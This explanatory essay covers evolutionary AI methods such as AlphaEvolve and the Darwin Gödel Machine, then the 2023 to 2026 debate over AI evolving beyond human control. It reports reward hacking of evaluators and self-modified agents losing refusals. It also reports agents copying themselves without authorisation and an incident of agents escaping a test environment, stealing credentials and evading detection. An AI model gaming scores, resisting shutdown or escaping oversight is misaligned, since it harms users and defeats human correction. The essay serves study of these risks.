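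A language model has learned from a large amount of human-written code, so it can change several lines that depend on one another. In one example from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the model enlarges a network that classifies images. A larger network is more likely to memorise its training images, so the same edit adds a setting to counteract this.

Selection still determines which changes spread, but the proposed changes now reflect what people have written. This makes it harder to tell why a trait evolved. A feature may be common in the final programs because it raised the score or because the language model often generates it. Researchers could separate these two causes by running the same system with parents picked at random and counting how often the feature still appears.

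*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 method that Joel Lehman and colleagues used to evolve programs for simulated robots. FunSearch, the direct predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, needs only thousands of suggestions, and can evolve hundreds of lines.

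### The AlphaEvolve loop

The user describes the problem, supplies a simple working program with markers around the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of the program. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for improving the parent.
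3. A language model writes an edit, which consists of passages to find and the text that should replace them.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function, often starting with easy tests so that it can drop weak programs early.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites to keep different kinds of good programs. The instructions in the prompt can also evolve, in a separate database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, calls the evaluator the fitness function and lists similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

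Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied repeatedly to smaller blocks.

To test whether the language model could have produced such results without evolution, the team gave it the same initial program every time instead of a parent from the database. The results were clearly worse on both problems tested. Using only a small language model also made the results worse on the one problem where the team tried it. The gains therefore depended on both selection and well-informed mutations.

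The evolved programs had features that the evaluation function did not specify. For matrix multiplication, the team started from a standard optimisation method and scored programs by how few multiplications they needed and how reliably they reached that number. Over 15 mutations, one lineage began to add random noise at several points, replace some values at random, and tighten and loosen a limit on the size of its numbers in regular cycles.

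### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine write the next mutation themselves, unlike AlphaEvolve's programs, which only solve problems that a user sets. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change instead, because such proofs are impractical.

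They evolved coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model's own weights never changed. The system worked as follows:

1. It picks parents from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
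3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working offspring. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

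| Agent | Tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |

Agent B solves the most tasks, but the system has already tried four changes to it, so agent C is more likely to become the next parent, and even agent A could still be chosen.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with three simpler versions:

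| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before evolution | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the tasks, and the system used the same tasks to choose parents, so the winning agent's score partly reflects luck on those tasks. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, so the real gain was smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison also favours the full system because it spent more money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run in which the first agent wrote all the changes or one in which the system kept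 only the latest agent.

Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot kept much less of its advantage when the team changed its language model. It scored 33.3% with one replacement model and 36.8% with another, compared with 32.0% and 35.6% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but on Polyglot most of the benefit seems to have been specific to the original model.

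### Improvements that nobody specified

Although the benchmarks counted only solved tasks, the agents acquired tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing an exact piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task, taking earlier ones into account, and to have a language model choose the best.

These features were new only to the agents, since ordinary text editors can already replace a piece of text. The training data of the model that suggested improvements presumably included such ideas, and the researchers had told the model to propose general features instead of fixes for one task. Evolution contributed by finding which version worked in this particular agent. The researchers found that different implementations of the same editing tool led to very different scores.

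Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent but had descendants that scored higher than any earlier agent. This resembles the harmful mutation that came just before EQU evolved in Avida. The version of the system that always picked the best agent would have been less likely to continue from those children.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems vary these parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in Hyperagents, the procedure that produces modifications can itself be modified.

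### Scores that rose without the intended result

A language model can also find loopholes, including complicated ones that take several lines of code to exploit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments and described their work in interviews. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacks a frequent failure but don't report what share of the experiments had them.

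The evolved programs could not alter the evaluation function, but they could return output it was not designed to handle. One participant reported a program that defined its own list type, in which "length" had a different meaning. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

Some participants also had to change the score to make progress possible. In one problem, the score counted how many planes were needed to cut every edge of a shape. Almost every small change left that number the same, so the score was a poor guide to whether a program was getting closer. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, with a large penalty for each one missed. Partial credit lets selection favor programs that cut more edges, but it can also reward programs that never solve the full problem, and the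 participant remarked that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting them all.

Before a run, a critique program built on a language model checked the experiment for known loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues, who designed the interface, say it caught common reward hacks and that users found it helpful. Reward hacks still often appeared during the runs. The study did not compare experiments with and without the critique, so the number of hacks it prevented is unknown. Participants also started with short runs and closed the loopholes they found before committing to a run of several days.

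The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case when Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce a fault in how the language model reported its use of tools. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications without fixing the fault, while another that partly fixed it scored lower, at 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the code that detected the fault because false fixes were more frequent when the agents could see it.

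### Agents that become less safe as they modify themselves

A change can also raise an agent's score while damaging something the score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful side effects when agents modify themselves. The paper tests four kinds of modification: retraining the language model, adding to the agent's memory, making or adopting tools, and rearranging the steps of the agent's work.

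In the retraining tests, every model trained on tasks it had generated itself became less safe in its responses to harmful requests, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Shao and colleagues had one coding agent build up a memory by working through SWE-bench for three rounds and writing down useful strategies. For a second coding agent, a search program tried 20 rounds of changes to the agent's procedure and kept the version that solved the most programming problems. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code. They also tried adding a short warning to the prompt, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

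| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Steps of work | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Steps of work | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new procedure produced three answers and combined them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be working malicious code instead of a harmless imitation.

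Memories could also lead to reward hacking. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent remembered actions that had earned good feedback, then received a new request. For example, a customer-service agent that remembered high ratings after refunds might offer a refund that no one had asked for. With several leading models, the agent's choice harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these figures measure how easily such memories mislead agents, not how often they form. In a separate simulation of 100 conversations, an agent's behaviour deteriorated suddenly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

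The tool tests used 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could make a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it in a second task where a security flaw mattered. Across eight language models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. In another test, the team hid malicious code in software that the agents could adopt. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of these programs, but an instruction to check for danger raised the rate to 69.0%.

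In most of these tests, one agent changed its own weights, notes or tools without being selected from a population of competing versions. The test of malicious software measured a single decision. Only the search for a better procedure clearly generated variants and selected them by score. Even there, showing how much selection contributed to the loss of safety would require a comparison with equally complicated procedures picked at random. The results are good evidence that self-modification can have harmful side effects, but weaker evidence about evolution.

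### Evolved personality descriptions

In 2024 Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita of Nagoya University evolved agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's genotype was a short description of a personality, whereas Axelrod had encoded each strategy as 70 letters. A language model worked out how someone with that personality would respond to recent moves. Agents with higher average payoffs left more offspring. To mutate a description, the language model rewrote it slightly to make it more cooperative or more selfish.

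Cooperative behaviour evolved, and cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly displaced one another. The evolved personality descriptions generally matched how the agents behaved. The researchers fixed the range from selfish to cooperative in advance but left the wording open, so two equally cooperative agents could have quite different personalities. In 2025 they extended the idea to a world where each agent carries a word, such as the name of an animal. A language model decides which of two words wins, and the winning word replaces the losing one.

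Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested in late 2024 whether the choice of language model affects which dispositions spread. Their agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to others, with each donation worth more to the recipient than to the donor. The more successful agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Groups that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative than groups that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Runs with the same model also varied considerably. A disposition that evolves this way therefore depends on both the rewards in the game and the model that writes and interprets the strategies.

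### Evolution strategies for training language models

Evolution can also change the language model itself. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune, or further adjust, trained models with up to eight billion weights. As with the Q*bert networks, the mutations were random noise, not proposals from a language model, and the weights moved towards the noise that scored well. But this method used every mutated copy instead of only the best ones, so the weights also moved away from noise that lowered the score.

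The team used only 30 copies per update, whereas the Q*bert networks, with 1.7 million weights, had needed 798. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method scored higher than standard reinforcement learning for every model the team tested.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for giving answers close to the length of the shortest correct answer. Some models trained with reinforcement learning began to produce short nonsense unless a penalty kept them close to the original model, but the evolved models did not, even without the penalty. They suggest that this is because reinforcement learning improves a single set of weights, while an evolution strategy favours a region in which many slightly different sets score well. A loophole that works only with very exact weights would therefore bring little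 reward.

That explanation would not cover a loophole that many different networks can use. An evolution strategy found the million-point error in Q*bert, so the method can also exploit scoring errors. The reward for short answers is also a narrow test. A stronger test would be to train models with both methods on programming tasks with known scoring flaws, and compare how often the models from each method exploit those flaws at the same level of genuine success.

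A 2026 preprint, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning tasks, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. A method could therefore resist one kind of reward hacking and still damage abilities that the score does not measure.

### Whether readable code is easier to explain

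Unlike a list of weights, a short evolved program can be almost self-explanatory. AlphaEvolve produced a rule that helps Google assign jobs to computers in its data centres:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a computer's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a computer with a high score. Suppose it needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A computer with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free gives *c* = *m* = 0.25 and a score of −2.5. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free gives *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 and a score of −5.8. The last two terms lower the second computer's score because the job would take a much larger share of its processors than of its memory, which could leave free memory that no other job can use.

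Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They preferred it to a system trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could more easily understand, predict and correct it.

Even here, the labels can mislead. The published code calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but the formula calculates what the job would use. Comments in evolved code may also be wrong. According to its comments, the matrix multiplication program uses noise to help exploration, but a researcher would have to remove the noise and rerun the program to check. Such knockouts are much easier in a program than in Thompson's chip.

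Longer programs lose much of the advantage. AlphaEvolve's programs can exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians in Bäuerle's study rarely judged them by reading the code. They looked at graphs of the score, pictures and the mathematical objects that the programs produced. Short summaries by a language model helped them decide which programs to examine more closely.

Prompts and personality descriptions are easier to read than code but harder to analyse, because their effect depends on the language model that interprets them. The three-answer procedure in Shao's experiment looked harmless until the researchers tested it on harmful requests. A description such as "fair but cautious" does not determine how an agent will act. Researchers can change one phrase and measure the effect, but to explain the effect they would have to examine the model's billions of weights.

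## The dispute over AI systems that evolve outside human control, 2023 to 2026

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine generate and test variants automatically, but people write the tests and can end the run. Since 2023, AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued about whether natural selection also acts on AI systems in general use, and what kind of system it would favour.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

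The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- *Variation*: individuals differ. Companies and users adapt AI systems to different tasks.
- *Retention*: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, and even a system trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
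- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt some systems and drop others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes do better. People are also less likely to switch off an agent they have come to depend on. Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and governments to use such agents and supervise them less, so careful developers will fall behind.

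His definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. If every copy is exact, the equation reduces to

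change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait and *w* is the number of copies that individual leaves. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

In an invented example, half of all agents are easy to switch off (*z* = 0) and half are hard to switch off (*z* = 1). If the easy ones leave two copies each and the hard ones three, the average *z* rises by 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so the share of hard-to-stop agents grows from 50% to 60%. If developers withdraw so many of the hard ones that each leaves only one copy, the average changes by −0.25/1.5 = −0.17, and their share falls to 33%. The equation holds in both cases, so although it applies to AI systems, it does not determine which traits will spread.

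### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich objected that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His three conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies than others, including breeding by people, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection, in which no one chooses. By contrast, dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or did not breed from them, and many breeds became obedient.

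Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, Boudry and Friederich argue, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. This does not make the systems safe, since an army might want lethal AI, just as some breeders wanted vicious dogs.

They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In typical biological evolution, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers can partly foresee the effects of a change, replace large parts of a system at once and borrow ideas from competitors.

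Hendrycks might answer that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers and regulators demanded it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. But earlier breeders' selection was not blind either, even though they knew nothing about genes and crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous.

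The comparison with aviation is weaker if an AI system's failure is hard to see. Everyone notices a plane crash, so passengers can avoid the airline, but customers would not know to avoid an AI system if neither they nor its developers had detected the fault.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

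### The warning about evolvable AI

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher argued in the journal PNAS that this condition might soon be met. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses its title term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises from open competition without such control.

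Genetic algorithms belong to the first scenario and Tierra to the second, since no one selected its parasites. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the benchmarks that decide which of its agents reproduce. He also quotes the PNAS article's main objections to the comparison with domestic animals:

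- Breeders selected animals for traits, such as the taste of their milk, that did not affect human control. Developers will select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control.
- No single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public.
- Even if a company selects for obedience, online platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack.

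Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that their differences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. The second point holds only as long as their aims really differ. A trait that helps a system get selected by most breeders could still spread widely.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three researchers also argue that a system can do serious harm without human-level intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects. They expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. Their main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction.

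They demand complete control because imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent makes three copies and defenders remove three quarters of them before they can copy themselves. Each agent then leaves 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 successors on average, and the population dies out. If a variant arises that loses only half of its copies, it leaves 1.5 successors on average and spreads. Imperfect control can therefore work only if it eliminates the population before such a variant appears.

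### How close AI systems are to copying themselves freely

Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, citing two recent preprints. They say that AI systems in one copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that systems in the other exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that the ability to self-copy did not evolve, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

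Evolution requires more than copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without heritable variation, so they spread but do not evolve. For a population of AI agents to evolve, copies would have to survive long enough to make more copies, and pass on changes that affect how many they make.

Tierra shows that a population can meet all these requirements without any intelligence, and that parasites can evolve soon afterward. But Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself and gave it processor time and memory. An AI agent on the internet would have to obtain computing power for each new copy, often against the wishes of the hardware's owner.

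A population that copies itself freely may still stop changing. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes simulated cells, controlled by small neural networks, that spread across a grid without any objective. In one long run, the cells filled the grid and then settled into stable colonies, with few cells dying or forming. In another run, with different settings, cells kept dying and being replaced, and the lineages stayed diverse.

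In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* wrote that the agents had stolen credentials and used many short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. The reader argued that the attack erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI.

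The attack shows that agents can act outside the limits people set. It would be evidence of evolution only if the agents had also passed changes on to later copies and some versions had spread more than others. Researchers could test for evolution directly by letting agents copy and edit themselves on a closed network, without scoring them, and recording which changes spread over many generations.

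### Whether people get the traits they select for

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong while people are still in control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously in one task in 10,000, 1,000 independent test tasks have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

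In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that until recently all breeders judged organisms this way. This is true, but a dog that behaves badly once can usually harm only those nearby, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system may share a rare fault.

Boudry also points out that chess computers became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it has no way to resist control. Programming agents are a better comparison. After Shao and colleagues used search to improve one such agent's working procedure, it refused far fewer harmful requests. This fits the concern that selecting for ability can weaken obedience, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of selection.

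The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would hide selfish aims from its developers only if it already had such aims, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. Boudry adds that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories based on patterns in their training data, and that developers retrain models that produce such text.

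Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during tests, even though they had no aims. Concealment therefore does not require an earlier selfish aim. Removing candidates that fail a test can favour both those that lack the unwanted trait and those that show it only outside the test. Retraining a model that appears deceptive could have the same effect if developers check the result with similar tests.

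However, Ofria noticed the problem and eventually solved it. His organisms are evidence that breeders can select for the wrong trait without noticing and later correct the mistake. They do not show whether developers would notice in time if a system understood its tests much better than a short Avida program does.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Regulators who wanted to act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would need a way to tell which scenario applies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in PNAS on 10 July, propose checking five properties of an AI system and its surroundings. Applied to two of the systems from earlier experiments, the check gives the following:

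| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies automatically | Programs copy themselves | A fixed rule picks parents, which edit a copy of their code |
| Passes on changes | In the program's instructions | In the agent's code |
| Produces variation | Through copying errors | Through edits by the agents |
| Undergoes selection | By survival in limited memory | By benchmark scores |
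| Has access to its surroundings | Only to the system's own memory | Through a tool for running commands |

Both systems have a working evolutionary loop, but neither is what Müller and colleagues fear. A useful threshold would therefore have to depend on the properties in combination, especially on whether agents can obtain computing power and start new copies without approval.

Rana and Singh's suggested rules for releasing agents focus on these abilities. An agent should not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should be able to identify and revoke every variant, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test whether the agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these are yes-or-no rules. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but do not say what they should be.

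They would also require developers to record how prompts, memories, tools and model versions descend from one another. In Avida, such records let Lenski and colleagues find the harmful mutation that came just before an important new ability. Records of AI systems would be harder to follow because developers can merge several models into one, while each Avida program has a single parent. People who release agents illegally are unlikely to keep records.

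### The burden of proof

Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should not wait for certainty, citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. According to that principle, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that society must prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. This goes further than the principle they quote, which covers only cost-effective measures.

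Boudry objects that precaution can do harm. He cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He considers a narrower principle for irreversible catastrophes, but doubts that technical AI experts are the right people to judge whether a system will develop its own goals.

He also expects an arms race between feral AI and its opponents rather than a final defeat for humanity. Defenders have held off computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that people drove several large animal species to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI on the human side. This assumes that the domesticated systems will be capable enough and remain obedient.

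Experiments with evolved agents cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. The cases collected in 2018 are a good reason to demand tests instead of assurances, but they don't provide a failure rate, and none had consequences outside the laboratory.

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the burden of proof matters mainly for broader controls. Absolute central control over AI reproduction would probably rule out publishing model weights, because anyone can copy published weights. The case for such a restrictive measure would be much stronger if researchers saw self-copying agents accumulate useful inherited changes on a closed network. The same evidence from the open internet could come too late, because the agents might already be very hard to remove.
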